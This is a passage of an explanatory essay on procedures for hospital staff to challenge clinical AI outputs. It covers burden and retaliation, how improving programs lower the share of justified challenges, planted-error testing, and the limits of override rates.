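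Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the doctor might choose a shorter course of blood thinners, using the program's output without fully accepting it. More generally, a procedure could have staff choose whichever safe option is easiest to reverse until somebody decides. A simpler rule would be to always follow the human's judgment, but people also override machines wrongly. Pozzi and colleagues cite a crash on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a theme park in England, which seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system.

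People who override a program need protection from the extra work this can create, as well as from a superior's anger. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a patient's thyroid lump harmless when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the specialist has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. An optional clause in KHI's template lets clinicians override alerts "without penalty and without requiring documentation of the reason."

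That removes most of the burden, but it also loses the reason for the challenge, which the hospital would need to fix the program. The person who receives the challenge could write down the reason instead. Liu and colleagues recommend explicit protection for anyone who slows down work to raise a safety concern. For naviHealth's case managers, this protection would have meant leaving disputed cases out of the length-of-stay target.

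A hospital cannot promise how a court will judge a decision, but it can at least record the program's error rate. Jurors in Bernstein's first study were more lenient when they knew the error rate, though the radiologist in that version had agreed with the AI.

It is still unclear whether any of these procedures helps staff catch errors. Joyce and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that there were no widely adopted practices for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. They describe Duke's procedure, in which staff can mark a safety report as involving AI, a clinical reviewer then joins the investigation, and dashboards track how often problems occur and how serious they are. But they give no figures on whether it has caught more errors or reduced harm. The Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, and CHAI, a coalition on health AI, describe their 2025 guidance as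 an initial, high-level document.

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), this was the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI, and it anticipates AI assistance and people and AI working as a team. The proposal responds to the requirement in the EU's AI Act that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override them. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules leave users to work out when an override is justified.

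### When most challenges are mistaken

Suppose a program gives 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Staff doubt 35 of the wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones, and challenge every output they doubt. Of their 130 challenges, 35 (27 percent) are justified.

The supplier then improves the program, so that only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong. The staff are as skilled as before, so they still doubt 70 percent of the wrong outputs and 10 percent of the right ones. Now only 7 of their 106 challenges, or about 7 percent, are justified. These numbers are invented, but the share of justified challenges will fall whenever a program improves and its users' skill stays the same.

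| | 50 wrong outputs | 10 wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs challenged | 35 | 7 |
| Right outputs challenged | 95 | 99 |
| Share of challenges that are justified | 27% | 7% |
| Challenges for each error caught | 3.7 | 15.1 |
| Errors left if staff override whatever they doubt | 110 | 102 |
| Errors left if a reliable check settles each doubt | 15 | 3 |

With the better program, staff raise about 15 challenges for every error they catch, so a challenge is worth making only if the harm from an error is at least 15 times the burden of a challenge. A two-minute look at the chart is easily worth it when the error could fill a dialysis patient's lungs with fluid, but an hour of a specialist's time may not be when the error would mean an inconvenient appointment. As programs improve, hospitals therefore have to make challenges less burdensome or keep them for outputs that could do serious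 harm.

Staff who overrode every output they doubted would again do more harm than good, increasing the better program's errors from 10 to 102. A challenge should therefore usually lead to a check before any override.

But they might not stay as skilled. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that when an AI model rarely makes errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur. They could then catch fewer than 7 of the 10.

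The staff are doing the same job as well as before, and 93 percent of their challenges are now mistaken only because the supplier has improved. A manager who looks only at the results might conclude that the staff have become worse. Punishing them for the supplier's improvement would be unfair, and it would also end the justified challenges, because nobody knows beforehand which 7 of the 106 those are.

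The earlier model of the decision to speak can be used to estimate how small a penalty would deter a challenge. Suppose again that preventing an error is worth 100, that a challenge has an 80 percent chance of being heard, and that there is no penalty for challenging as such. With a 27 percent chance of being right, a person who weighs the possible penalty against the benefit will tolerate a penalty of up to about 29 for being wrong. At 7 percent, she will tolerate less than 6, so an embarrassing conversation with the ward manager could be enough to silence her.

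Some people challenge outputs badly. Someone who doubted one output in ten at random would be right 5 percent of the time with the original program, almost as often as skilled staff are right with the better one. Such a person should get more practice with the program's typical mistakes, because punishment would only teach them to keep quiet. Discipline makes sense for someone who knowingly invents objections, for example to avoid work.

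### Measuring whether the procedure works

A hospital can tell skilled staff from people who object at random only if it knows how often they challenge wrong outputs and how often they challenge right ones. This is difficult to measure in ordinary work, because nobody may ever find out that an unchallenged output was wrong. AMA (2026), a resolution submitted to the American Medical Association in April, asks for regular meetings to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. Those meetings could reveal errors in outputs that nobody had doubted, but they would take a lot of doctors' time.

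Planting errors is more practical. Liu and colleagues suggest exercises that include plausible AI mistakes, and a hospital could use the same cases as a test. The test should also include correct outputs that look odd, so that staff can't score well by objecting to everything. It is safest to use simulated patients, because on a real ward somebody would have to stop each planted error before it reached a patient, as Hofling's observer did with the overdose. Staff should know that such tests happen but not when, though even knowing this much may make them more alert than usual.

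Planting errors also provides enough cases to estimate how often staff catch them. If staff catch 7 of 10 natural errors, their true catch rate could be from about 40 to 89 percent. If they catch 35 of 50 planted ones, the range narrows to between 56 and 81 percent.

A justified challenge doesn't help if the answer comes too late. The hospital should time each challenge from when someone raises it until a person with authority decides, and compare that with how long the patient could safely wait. An average can hide the worst cases. If nine challenges are answered in two minutes each and one takes two hours, the average is under 14 minutes, but the two-hour delay may have involved a patient with sepsis. The hospital also has to count how often the answers were right, because a contact who rejects 15 of the 35 justified challenges lets through 15 errors that staff had caught.

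The consequences for people who spoke up are the hardest thing to measure, and a policy against retaliation does not show that none occurred. Six months later, the hospital could compare the shifts, appraisals and disciplinary records of frequent challengers with those of similar colleagues, and ask both groups whether they would challenge the program again. The answers from people whose challenges were mistaken matter most, because if they have stopped speaking up, the hospital will probably lose their justified challenges too.

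Many organisations already measure the share of outputs that staff override. KHI advises chief medical officers to review override patterns, because an alert that many clinicians reject may have the wrong threshold. A high override rate is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether the program or the staff are at fault.

In the original example, staff who overrode everything they challenged would have an override rate of 13 percent. A group that overrode 5 of the wrong outputs and 125 of the right ones would have the same rate but miss nine-tenths of the errors. If the program became five times more accurate, the first group's rate would fall only to 10.6 percent. The rate also leaves out staff who raised a doubt, got a good answer and followed the program, and staff who noticed a sick patient the program had missed.

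A low rate is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the program is excellent, that nobody is checking it, or that people are afraid to disagree. At naviHealth, a low rate would mainly have been evidence that staff were keeping to the length-of-stay target.
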